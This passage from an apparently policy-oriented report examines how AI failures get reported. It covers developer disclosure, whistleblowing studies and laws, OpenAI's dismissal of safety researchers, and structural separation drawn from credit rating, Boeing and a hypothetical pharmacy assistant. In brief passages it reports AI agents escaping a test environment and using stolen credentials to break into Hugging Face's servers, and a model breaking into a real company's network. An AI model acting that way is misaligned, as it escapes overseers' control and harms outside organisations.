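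Outsiders may learn little even when a developer reports an incident. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. Starting in 2027, its Office of Emergency Services will publish only an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies. This confidentiality may encourage developers to report more, since it protects them from bad publicity, but a customer choosing between two models won't know which one had the incident.

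### Why developers disclose failures voluntarily

Promoters do not always hide failures when they can. Anthropic published incidents that California's law probably did not require it to report. In doing so, it warned competitors about a dangerous test setup and gave critics and regulators evidence against its own models. Some of its staff may have thought that other developers and the hacked organizations needed to know.

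Disclosure can also benefit the company. Investors may react less badly to a failure if the company reveals it first, as with cyber-attacks. A developer that publishes first can explain the incident in its own words, describe what it has fixed and show regulators that it can be trusted to investigate itself. Openness about failures also supports the marketing of a company that sells itself on safety.

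A developer that admits its model broke into a real company's network also advertises what the model can do, which may impress customers who want software that finds security flaws. Developers benefit less from admitting failures that make a model look incompetent, such as inventing a drug in a patient's record. If developers disclose mainly the failures that make their models look powerful, the public will hear more about break-ins than about ordinary errors.

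An outside auditor could identify failures that developers left out of their reports by searching every developer's network logs for connections between test systems and the internet, investigating which connections led to break-ins, and checking whether the developer had disclosed each break-in.

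## What whistleblowing studies show about bypassing the promoter

An outside auditor needs permission or a legal order to search a developer's network logs, but some of the developer's employees already know what is in them. Suppose an engineer at an AI scribe company finds that the software adds a drug nobody mentioned to one in 500 notes. The product manager, who has a sales target, files the problem as a formatting bug, and the hospitals that use the scribe never hear about it. The engineer can drop the matter or report it within the company to someone who doesn't answer to the manager, such as the legal department, the board or a hotline. The engineer can also tell an outsider, such as a regulator, a hospital or a journalist.

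The management researchers Janet Near and Marcia Miceli define *whistleblowing* as the disclosure of illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices by a current or former member of an organization to someone who may be able to act. This includes both going over the manager's head and telling an outsider. An employee who reports internally gets past the product manager, but the company still decides whether the hospitals find out.

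A disclosure is *protected* if the law forbids the employer from punishing the person who makes it. Protection usually depends on who that person is, what they disclose and whom they tell. The law might protect the engineer for telling a regulator that the company had lied to a hospital, but not for telling a newspaper the same thing, or for telling the regulator about a danger that involves no lawbreaking. Even a protected employee can lose their job and have to sue to get it back.

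### Who exposes corporate fraud

The best-known evidence on who speaks up comes from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They started with shareholder lawsuits, dropped those that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, and read about 800 news articles on each remaining case to find out who first revealed the alleged fraud. The figures here come from the September 2009 draft and may differ slightly from those published in the Journal of Finance in 2010.

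In 64 of the cases the company revealed the problem itself, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. Outsiders or individual employees exposed the other 152:

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit if the share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| The media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
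| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Others, including the stock market regulator (7%) | About 18% |

Employees exposed more frauds than any other group, but only about 27 in nine years. Dyck and colleagues think few frauds can happen without several employees knowing. If so, employees at most of the other companies knew and either kept quiet or spoke up without effect. Some may have secretly tipped off a journalist, in which case the study would have credited the media.

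Of the employee whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. That is about 14 people out of only 17. The whistleblower stayed anonymous in the other 37% of employee cases, although another passage of the draft puts this at 45%. About five of the 17 were also suing for wrongful dismissal. Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether these companies had fired people for raising the fraud internally, or whether the employees had exposed it in revenge for losing their jobs.

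Outside auditors also suffered. Half of those who exposed a client's fraud soon lost that client, compared with about 15% of auditors when somebody else exposed the fraud.

Money seems to encourage employees to come forward. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reveals a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. These rewards are most often available in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care (about 9 of 22) and 14% of those in other industries (about 18 of 130). Three whistleblowers whose cases had settled received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million after waiting five to ten years.

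A smaller share of lawsuits against health care companies were frivolous than in other industries, which suggests that rewards did not lead to more false accusations. Dyck and colleagues also found that neither heavier regulation nor flatter management explained the difference between the industries, but they could not rule out everything else that makes health care unusual, such as the professional duties of doctors and nurses. Their result on legal protection was less encouraging. They found no evidence that the stronger protection Congress gave corporate whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect, though their data end only two years later.

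The engineer at the scribe company could seek a reward only if the company had committed fraud. Knowingly giving the veterans' health service false accuracy figures to win a contract might count as fraud, but selling a scribe that makes more mistakes than doctors realize would not by itself.

### The cases that never surface

Dyck and colleagues could study only frauds that became public, not those that nobody caught or that someone inside the company stopped early. The 82% is therefore a poor guide to what happens to whistleblowers in general.

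Suppose 1,000 employees each see a serious problem, and 600 say nothing, 350 report it internally and 50 go to an outsider. If employers punish 10% of the internal reporters and 80% of those who go outside, they punish 75 of the 400 people who speak up, or 19%. A researcher who learns of cases from newspapers would mostly see the 50 who went outside, and would estimate that employers punish about 80% of people who speak up.

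But people who expect severe punishment are the least likely to speak. The 600 may include many who would have lost their careers by speaking, so even the 80% could understate the risk the group faced. Dyck and colleagues say of their own figures that those who came forward presumably had less to lose, or more to gain, than those who didn't.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by surveying a whole workforce, including people who saw something and stayed silent. Near and Miceli analyzed such surveys of US federal employees. Most employees who had reported wrongdoing described no retaliation, and the most common reason for staying silent was a belief that nothing would be done. Hospital staff likewise complained most about never hearing back. But a survey of current employees misses anyone whose employer has already forced them out, and federal employees are harder to fire than engineers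 at a private company.

Together, these studies suggest that employees who raise a problem internally are more often ignored than punished, but that those publicly identified as the source of a scandal face a serious risk of retaliation. An employer that wants more reports therefore has to show that it acts on them, as well as promise not to retaliate.

### Hotlines and lawsuits

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied employees who reported problems inside their company. They used about 15 years of anonymized records from NAVEX, which runs hotlines and reporting websites for employers, according to an interview with Welch on the legal news site JD Supra. NAVEX's customers include more than half of the Fortune 500, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*.

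Companies whose staff made more internal reports were more profitable, had fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid less when they had them, according to a summary by the anti-corruption research center U4. Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, conclude that a large number of reports can mean that managers are trying to deal with problems early, not necessarily that the company has more of them. Edmondson reached much the same conclusion about hospital units with many reported drug errors.

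Some executives nevertheless told the researchers that their goal was to receive no reports. In an article on NAVEX's website, Stubben and Welch point out that a company can easily achieve this by not telling employees about the hotline. They also cite a 2014 survey in which nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

The study can't show that hotlines prevent lawsuits. A well-run company may have both a busy hotline and few lawsuits because its managers are competent and its staff trust them. NAVEX sells hotlines, so it had an interest in the result, although nothing suggests that it influenced it. A stronger test would introduce a hotline at a company's branches at different times and have outsiders measure misconduct at all of them.

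Lawsuits and fines are also an imperfect measure of hotlines because they count only the problems outsiders found out about. A company with a busy hotline may have fewer lawsuits because it fixes problems, or because it hears about them in time to settle them quietly. If the scribe engineer's report led the company to fix the software but not to tell the hospitals, the hotline would prevent future errors without making patients safer if their records already contained an invented drug.

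### Why AI employees may have no violation to report

An AI company can take a serious risk without breaking any law, whereas fraud is always illegal. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, ask what would have happened if an employee had foreseen the escape and warned the government. It is unclear whether any law would have protected that employee. The main federal whistleblower law protects people who report dangers to the public, but only if they work for the government. Protection for private employees generally depends on reporting particular kinds of wrongdoing, which do not obviously include running a test environment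 that might fail.

Confidentiality agreements make the decision to report a failure harder, because an employee who isn't sure whether the law protects a warning also has to consider whether it breaches a contract. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", complaining that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns.

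AI companies often pay staff partly in equity, a share in the company that can be worth far more than a salary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million of it by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Equity also influences people who never consider reporting a problem publicly. An engineer whose savings depend on the company's value has a reason to hope that a failure is minor, and may come to believe it is.

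In a small team, anonymity offers little protection. If six people saw the results of a failed safety test and two of them argued against releasing the model, an anonymous report leaves the manager with two obvious suspects. A failure is also less likely to come out when fewer people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 3% chance of telling an outsider, regardless of what the others do. The chance that at least one will talk is about 70% if 40 people know, 26% if ten know, and 17% if six know. If exposure is four times as harmful to the company as reporting, the company does better to report when the chance of exposure is above 25%. It would therefore do better to report a failure that ten people knew about and to hide one that only six did.

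### Protection in California, the EU and Congress

*California SB 53* (2025), which requires frontier developers to report certain incidents, also protects some of their staff who blow the whistle. A 2019 EU directive protects whistleblowers and has explicitly covered violations of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress in May 2025.

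| | California's SB 53 | EU directive | Grassley's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, suppliers, shareholders, job applicants and former staff | Employees and contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the state's rules for frontier developers | Violations of EU law, including the AI Act | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a violation of law |
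| Who can receive the report | The Attorney General, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, or certain colleagues who can investigate | The company, public authorities and, under some conditions, the public | People inside and outside the company |

SB 53 helps against underreporting in one respect, by protecting a safety employee who tells the Attorney General that a developer failed to report an incident as the law requires. If the developer punishes the employee, the employee has to show only that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. They do not have to show a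 report to a director or officer it accuses.

The law leaves out most of the people who might see a failure. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) lists the excluded groups: contractors, consultants, outside auditors, and employees whose work doesn't directly concern critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. Excluded employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law to report a legal violation, but not a lawful danger. Under the AI law, a danger counts only if a single incident could reach the threshold for a catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths, so an AI scribe that harms patients one at a time in hundreds of hospitals would not qualify.

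Luskin also objects that employees would need more than a good-faith belief that a risk is foreseeable and material. This overstates the burden somewhat, because the law requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists. But a cautious employee may still keep quiet if they can't tell whether a judge would consider 50 deaths foreseeable. Luskin adds that the law permits companies to send disputes to private arbitration and does not specify whether a fired employee can recover lost pay.

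The EU's whistleblowing directive covers far more people. According to Koivula and Koch's guide to the directive, employers with at least 50 staff must have an internal reporting channel and give feedback within three months, but whistleblowers can go straight to the authorities if they prefer. They can tell the press only in limited circumstances, such as when nobody has acted on an earlier report or the public is in imminent danger. They don't have to be right, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported.

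The European Commission's AI Office opened its own reporting tool in November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) describes a secure inbox that lets the office ask anonymous whistleblowers questions. This is an advantage over ordinary anonymous forms, which often leave investigators unable to follow up.

EU protection has gaps too. It applies only to employees who report a suspected violation of EU law, and Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the directive covers risks from a model that a company uses only internally. National versions of the directive also differ. The directive would probably not protect an engineer who lives in San Francisco and has an American contract, even if the engineer reported a model that millions of Europeans use.

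Grassley's proposal would fill the largest gap in American whistleblower law by protecting people who warn about serious dangers that are not illegal. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it would also stop employers from requiring staff to agree in advance to arbitration. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed adding nearly identical protections to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. Members of Congress were still arguing over the defense bill's contents in mid-November (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*).

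Even under a strong law, it is hard to prove why someone lost their job. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had recently objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, treat the case as part of a pattern but acknowledge that almost nobody could prove it was retaliation.

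### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026 a similar dispute broke out over three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. A week later the three published a letter to several of OpenAI's safety oversight groups, in which they denied mishandling sensitive information.

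OpenAI responded on October 9 that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It called this a breach of trust and denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company did not give details of what they had shared.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and according to the letter had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

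In the letter, the researchers also worried that the dismissals, and OpenAI's statements about them, had made former colleagues afraid to speak and disagree openly about safety. The researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. An independent reviewer would need to see what the researchers sent, which rules applied, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who shared similar material. A company that lets in outside evaluators has legitimate secrets to protect, such as unfixed security flaws. But if employees can't tell which conversations with an evaluator might get them fired, they may withhold information the evaluator needs.

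SB 53 might not help in a dispute of this kind. Its list of people who can receive a protected report includes an employee's superiors but not outside evaluators such as METR. It is also unclear whether the three were whistleblowers in the usual sense, since Korbak describes talking to METR as an ordinary part of the work.

OpenAI could investigate whether colleagues have actually become more afraid by having an outside body survey its safety staff anonymously. From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of the reports that safety employees make under SB 53. The summary will combine the figures for all developers, so it will not show whether staff at any one company are reporting less.

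### Rare cases or routine data

Whistleblowers are a poor source of routine incident data. Employees exposed 27 or so frauds, or three a year across all large American companies, while the veterans' health service alone receives about 180,000 patient safety reports a year. An engineer might risk a career to report an AI scribe that invents drugs in one note out of 500, but would be unlikely to do so for a single wrong note.

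The number of whistleblowers is also a poor measure of how safe a system is, because it depends on the law, the size of the team, the rewards on offer and how the last person to speak up was treated. Internal hotlines receive many more reports, but mostly about matters such as theft, harassment and accounting. A confidential scheme designed for reporting near misses would be a better way to count them, and using it takes much less courage than whistleblowing.

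A whistleblower can show that the routine data are wrong. The scribe engineer could tell a regulator that the company has labeled 4,000 reports of invented drugs as formatting bugs. The regulator could then demand the original reports, count them and compare the total with what the company had disclosed. This would reveal thousands of failures, even though the engineer had not seen most of them.

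Reporting a serious case like this can be very valuable. The US stock market regulator's whistleblower rewards program has led to more than $6.3 billion in financial penalties since 2010, according to Koivula and Koch. The possibility of a whistleblower can also make a company report failures it would otherwise have hidden, and nobody counts those as whistleblowing cases. But the engineer has to discover the mislabeled reports first, which is unlikely if only the product manager can open the file.

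## Separating reporting from promotion inside an organization

A company could make mislabeled failures easier to find by letting someone other than the product manager open the file. *Structural separation* goes further by giving the jobs of promoting the system and reporting its failures to people with different superiors, pay and career prospects.

Suppose a pharmacy chain introduces an AI assistant that answers customers' questions about their medicines. A digital director has to get customers to use it, and a new safety office handles its failures. The office can fail if the director keeps any one of five powers:

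| Power the director keeps | How the safety office fails |
|---|---|
| Receiving reports | Complaints go to the director's help desk, which forwards only those it considers serious. |
| Classifying them | The office sees every complaint, but the director's team has already labeled a wrong dose "unclear wording". |
| Sending them outside | The office counts 40 wrong doses, but the director has to approve its report to the regulator and never does. |
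| Setting pay | The head of the office gets a smaller bonus after a year with many reports. |
| Dismissing staff | The head reports everything until the director appoints someone more accommodating. |

Whoever controls pay and dismissal can influence the other decisions without giving an order. A safety officer who expects a bad review may start to judge borderline cases as the director would.

### Two teams using the same model

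Credit rating agencies grade debt by how likely it is to be repaid. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they also graded collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which pool many loans or bonds and sell investors slices with different levels of risk. *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compared two departments of one large agency. The ratings team gave CDOs their first grades and had to maintain good relations with the banks that created them. The surveillance team monitored the CDOs afterward and brought in no business.

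The initial rating team and the surveillance team used the same computer model, but each made its own estimates of the quality of the pooled assets and how likely they were to default together. The conference version of the study covers 355 CDOs that the surveillance team examined within 180 days of the first rating. On average, the surveillance team estimated that defaults were 14.9% more closely linked than the rating team had. It graded the assets at least one notch worse in 36.8% of the CDOs and at least one notch better in 9.9%. By its estimates, about a fifth of the CDOs had at least one slice that did not deserve the top rating, AAA.

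The ratings team often worked before the pool was complete, so the assets might have changed between the two estimates. But Griffin and Tang found a similar gap for pools that were already full or nearly full. The gap also appeared when less than three months separated the estimates, and before the mortgage market collapsed in 2007.

The surveillance team's estimates were also more accurate. Each one-unit difference between the teams' measures of linked defaults was associated with 3.61 times the odds of a later downgrade. The average difference was only 0.116 units, which corresponds to about 16% higher odds, so a typical disagreement was a useful but modest warning.

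Better resources probably don't explain why the surveillance team was more accurate, since people in the industry generally believed that the ratings team had more staff and higher pay. But the surveillance team examined more deals, and the ratings team seems to have had more discretion over its estimates. The surveillance team may therefore have been more accurate partly because it followed standard procedures more closely. Giving both teams the same files on the same day, with the same rules, would show how much of the gap in accuracy came from the ratings team's interest in winning business.

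Griffin and Tang conclude that the agency seemingly ignored surveillance's warnings, but the check they describe shows only that the doubtful slices still had their AAA grades when surveillance first reported. It doesn't show what the agency did next. If the agency did nothing, surveillance could classify a problem but not change what investors were told.

### Rotating the people who report

A company can also regularly replace the people who judge failures. The Argentine loan officers rated their borrowers more honestly when they were likely to be replaced soon, but rotation can make people careless.

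Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, studied crop loans at a state-owned Indian bank. The farmers had no financial records and paid no taxes, so loan officers relied mainly on their own impressions. Farmers repaid each loan in one sum after 12 months. Officers changed branches after about three years, so an officer in the third year knew that a successor would probably have to collect the loan.

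Loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected stay were 10% more likely to default than earlier loans, and the figure rose to 18% for the last three months and 22% for the last month. When a loan failed, the bank could not tell whether the old officer had chosen the borrower badly or the new one had neglected to collect, so neither had much reason to try hard. These late loans did worse even when the officer unexpectedly stayed, which suggests that officers had chosen borrowers carelessly because they expected to leave.

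Rotation did improve one decision, whether to lend to borrowers who had defaulted before. Officers were less likely to lend to them near the end of a posting than at the beginning. The bank kept a record of past defaulters, so a successor could easily look it up and expose a bad decision.

Bhowal and colleagues measured loan quality, not the honesty of reports, but their result suggests when rotation would help with AI failures. If the pharmacy chain stores every conversation, a new safety analyst can reopen the previous analyst's cases and see which were wrongly closed. If it stores only a note saying "customer misunderstood", the new analyst can't check those cases, and either analyst can blame the other for a missed failure.

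Moving analysts at unpredictable times would make it harder to plan around a departure date, but it would also weaken the incentive to be honest. If analysts stay for three years on average and are equally likely to leave in any month, the chance of a replacement within the next three months is always about 8%. At the Argentine bank, that chance reached 58% near the end of the third year.

### Safety officers required by law

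Some laws already require companies to make a particular person or unit responsible for safety reporting. Under the EU's medical device regulation, each manufacturer needs a person responsible for regulatory compliance, whose duties include ensuring that it reports incidents. The manufacturer must not disadvantage this person for doing the job properly. Small companies can use an outside expert. But the law allows this person's boss to also be in charge of sales, and a compliance officer denied a promotion for reporting incidents would struggle to prove that this was the reason.

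Companies that sell medicines in the EU must have a qualified person for pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of side effects. The company chooses and pays this person, but has to name them to regulators and give them enough authority to influence how it monitors safety. Regulators can inspect the monitoring system, so a qualified person who objects to a commercial decision can point out that an inspector may ask about it.

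Until February 2026, US rules required a medical device maker to have a "formally designated unit" to receive, review and evaluate complaints, and to record who decided not to investigate a complaint and why. The current rules adopt an international quality standard, under which the maker must assign responsibility for these tasks. Neither version requires the people who handle complaints to have a different boss from the people who sell the product.

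The effect of these rules on reporting is hard to measure because each applied to a whole industry at once. A complaint unit doesn't guarantee prompt reports. From 2019 to 2022, US device makers had to have one, but nearly 30% of their adverse event reports were late or impossible to check. Reporting might have been worse without the units. Researchers could learn more by comparing companies whose safety officer answers to the board with those whose officer answers to a commercial manager.

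### Boeing's engineers with two roles

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets about 1,000 Boeing employees approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on its behalf. When they do this work, the law treats them as representatives of the FAA and requires them to act independently of Boeing. On large aircraft projects, companies' own staff routinely do more than 90% of the certification work, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce*.

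Boeing's 737 MAX crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing employees had approved the final design of MCAS after a change made it much riskier, according to BloombergQuint. The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing's internal documents from 2015 onward described a failure as "catastrophic" if the pilot took more than 10 seconds to react. Boeing found no record of sharing these documents with the FAA. The head of engineering on the 737 MAX told the committee that he hadn't known about the 10-second finding when he approved MCAS.

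A whistleblower gave the committee a survey Boeing conducted in 2016 while seeking approval for the 737 MAX. More than 520 of the employees who acted for the FAA took part. Of those who responded, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of that group had encountered it more than once. Their explanations included heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion caused by a "dual role", in which the same engineer advised Boeing as an expert and judged its work for the FAA.

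Later surveys gave these figures:

| Year | Employees who perceived interference |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 40.1% |
| 2022 | 13.9% |
| 2023 | 12.1% |
| 2024 | 8.9% |

Boeing ran the 2019 survey itself but hired an outside company in 2022, so the large fall between the two may partly reflect different questions. The 2024 survey asked only about the previous 12 months. If the 2019 survey covered a longer period, it would have picked up more cases. The later decline is more convincing, and Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) describes the improvement from 2022 to 2025 as statistically significant. Even 8.9% is about 54 people who perceived interference in a single year while acting for a regulator. A third of the staff did not answer, and they may include some of the most fearful.

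Fear of retaliation fell less, from 37.1% in 2019 to 24.1% in 2022. According to The Spokesman-Review, Eugene Soltes, the Harvard professor who designed the 2022 survey, said about 20% of employees at any large multinational report such fear. But most employees of a multinational don't make safety decisions for the government, so an ordinary level of fear may be too high for those who do.

In 2021 the FAA itself interviewed 32 of the staff. Levin, in *Boeing employees' safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*, reports that 35% of them, or 11 people, raised conflicts of interest and a lack of independence. With so few interviews, the true share could have been from about 20% to 52%, even if the FAA had picked the employees at random.

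According to CBS News, one of these employees described having to explain a refusal to a manager, and indicated that the company then looked for another engineer to approve the work. This tactic can get a faulty part approved even when the reviewers are independent. If each has a 20% chance of wrongly approving the part, a manager who can ask four of them in turn has a 59% chance of getting an approval. Whoever receives reports therefore also needs the power to decide who handles each one.

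### A new structure on paper

Boeing moved the administration of these employees away from its design teams in 2021 and gave them an ombudsperson in 2022. An expert panel then spent a year examining the company, interviewing more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA. It published its findings in February 2024 as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

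The panel found that the reorganization had reduced opportunities for retaliation but not eliminated them, particularly in decisions about salaries and furloughs. Although their supervisors had changed "on paper", some engineers still reported to the old ones and had little or no contact with the new ones. Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure. In the yearly audit of engineers' work for the FAA, one of the assessors could be the company supervisor who controlled their pay and career.

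Boeing also had a confidential reporting system, Speak Up, but employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. Managers did not consistently enter these reports into the company's safety system. A manager who decided employees' pay, promotion and discipline could also end up investigating their reports.

Executives had little financial incentive to correct this. The FAA panel calculated that product safety accounted for about 4% of the annual bonus for 2022.

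During the panel's review, a Boeing employee pressured one of the FAA's representatives to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, according to FAA (2025). The representative had already found that the plane did not meet the standards. The FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for this and hundreds of other violations that occurred between September 2023 and February 2024. Boeing's payment went undisclosed, according to Ryan (2026).

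Boeing has since changed more of its structure. By the end of 2024, its delegated engineers had spent a full year reporting to supervisors with certification experience. The company also stopped assigning Speak Up reports to the filer's direct manager. The number of reports more than tripled from 2023 to 2024. The new rule may have helped, but employees could also have reported more because Boeing made the system easier to use and trained nearly 160,000 employees, or because a panel blew out of one of its planes in flight in January 2024.

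In July 2026 the FAA decided to let Boeing resume certifying all of its 737 MAX and 787 planes, according to AP's *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying planes after years of safety efforts* (2026). This will test whether the new structure still works under pressure to deliver planes.

### From a customer's complaint to an outside report

The pharmacy chain could avoid many of Boeing's problems by deciding in advance what its adoption team, the staff who work for the digital director, may do at each step:

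| Step | Safety office | Adoption team |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Receives it with the conversation attached | Gets a copy but can't edit or close it |
| Harm | Records what happened to the customer | No vote |
| Cause | Searches the logs and asks questions | Supplies facts about versions, settings and known faults |
| Classification | Decides, using written definitions | Can add a written objection but has no vote |
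| Repair | Tests whether it worked | Chooses and builds it |
| Outside report | Signs and sends it | Can correct technical facts but has no vote |

Suppose a customer asks the assistant about a missed blood-pressure tablet. It tells her to take two the next day, and she faints. She presses the "report a problem" button, which sends the conversation to the safety office. A pharmacist there records the wrong advice and the fainting before hearing any explanation, because one from the adoption team could influence how serious the case seems.

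The adoption team has two working days to supply the facts. If it misses the deadline, the safety office classifies the case without the team's input. The team replies that the customer's question was ambiguous and that an update on Monday changed how the assistant handles missed doses. Both facts could help the office find the cause, but the case is still classified as an incident because the assistant gave dangerous advice and a customer was hurt.

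The office then searches the logs for similar answers since Monday and finds 30. None of those customers has reported an injury. The office contacts them to correct the advice and records each case as a near miss unless the customer was harmed. It needs direct access to the logs because the adoption team, if asked to run the search, could choose a narrow search term or take a month to reply.

The head of the safety office sends the report to the regulator without needing anyone's approval. The company's lawyers can remove the customer's name and correct legal errors, but they can't delay the report or change its category. If the digital director disagrees, the objection goes in the file and the report still goes out on time.

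A board committee sets the pay of the office's head, which doesn't depend on how many people use the assistant or how many failures the office reports. Only the board can dismiss the head, and it has to record its reasons. Staff in the office should also have a career path that doesn't depend on the digital director, because an analyst who hopes to join the adoption team next year has a reason to please that team now.

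Someone outside both teams should check the cases that the office closes. Suppose the office gets 400 complaints in a month, classifies 40 as failures and closes the other 360. A reviewer rereads 90 of the closed cases, chosen at random, and finds 5 failures. That suggests about 20 failures among all 360, so the office identified 40 of about 60 failures, or 67%. This figure leaves out failures that no customer noticed, which the reviewer can estimate only by reading a random sample of all conversations.

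The board also wants the assistant to succeed, so it could still weaken the office by appointing a timid head or cutting its budget. But it would have to do so openly, whereas an adoption team that controls the complaints can leave failures out of its reports without anyone else knowing.

### Internal audit at AI developers

Large companies often have an internal audit team that checks whether the company manages its risks properly. The team reports to the board rather than to the executives whose work it examines. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, Jonas Schuett proposes the same arrangement for AI companies. He argues that it would give boards a more accurate picture of the risks and could give whistleblowers someone to contact.

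The safety office decides whether a particular wrong answer is a failure, and an internal auditor would check whether the office hears about wrong answers and classifies them consistently. At a frontier developer, the auditor could review a random sample of tickets labeled "bug" for harms and near misses.

An audit would supplement the quarterly reports that directors receive under California's SB 53, because it might find failures that no employee had reported.

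Boeing offers a partial precedent. In January 2025 its internal auditors began inspecting products at five commercial aircraft sites without notice, in addition to their scheduled audits. Unannounced inspections are useful because a team that knows the date can tidy its records beforehand. An AI developer could get a similar benefit by giving auditors permanent access to its logs, so that nobody knows which week's logs they will examine.

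AI companies often pay people partly in shares, which would give auditors paid this way a financial stake in the company. The company could pay auditors only in cash, but it might then struggle to hire people who understand the models. The board also has to act on what the auditors find. It could commit to answering each serious finding in writing by a fixed date, which would at least make warnings harder to ignore.

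### Cost, expertise and ownership

A separate safety office costs money, but it doesn't necessarily need a large staff. If the pharmacy chain's office spends 20 minutes on each of its 400 monthly complaints, the complaints take about 133 hours. Rereading 90 closed cases takes another 30 hours, and checking 1,000 random conversations at three minutes each takes 50. The total is 213 hours a month, a little more than one full-time job, though serious incidents would take longer.

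Separating reporting from promotion is harder for a small company. If it gets ten complaints a month, a safety officer would have only a few hours of work and would probably spend the rest of the month helping to sell the product. The company could share an outside officer with other companies, as small device makers can in the EU. It could also separate only the most important decisions, for example by letting the adoption team handle complaints about tone but sending every report of a possible injury to the outside officer.

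Separation can also stop people from sharing what they know. Some of Boeing's delegated engineers and their colleagues hesitated to discuss whether a design met the rules, and some employees saw heated discussions about this as interference. The panel recommended making clear that delegated engineers could mentor colleagues and help them prepare their evidence. It also worried that experienced engineers were leaving without being replaced, although the pandemic and retirements explain at least some of the departures.

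The pharmacy chain's design deals with this by requiring the adoption team to supply facts. The credit rating study also suggests that people outside the business side can judge a product well. But the surveillance team in that study had the same model as the ratings team and received information about the assets. A safety office without the assistant's logs would be much less able to judge the assistant.

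The remaining objection is that product teams may stop caring about safety if it becomes another department's job. An engineer who expects the safety office to catch every dangerous answer may test the next version less carefully. The FAA takes this concern seriously and describes safety management as "a decision-maker's tool", not a program separate from business decisions.

The adoption team should remain responsible for preventing and repairing failures, even though it doesn't count them. The company could tie part of the team's bonus to the assistant's failure rate, but that would give the team a reason to pressure whoever measures it. A rate based on complaints would be the easiest to manipulate, because the team could make the "report a problem" button harder to find. A rate based on randomly chosen conversations would be safer, as long as the team can't choose the conversations or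 who reads them.

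## Separating reporting from promotion through outside bodies

The pharmacy chain's safety office would still work for a company that wants its AI assistant to succeed. A government can assign some of the reporting to an outsider, such as an auditor, a research agency or an accident investigator. But an outsider who depends on the company for work may have as much reason to hide failures as an employee does. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

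### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

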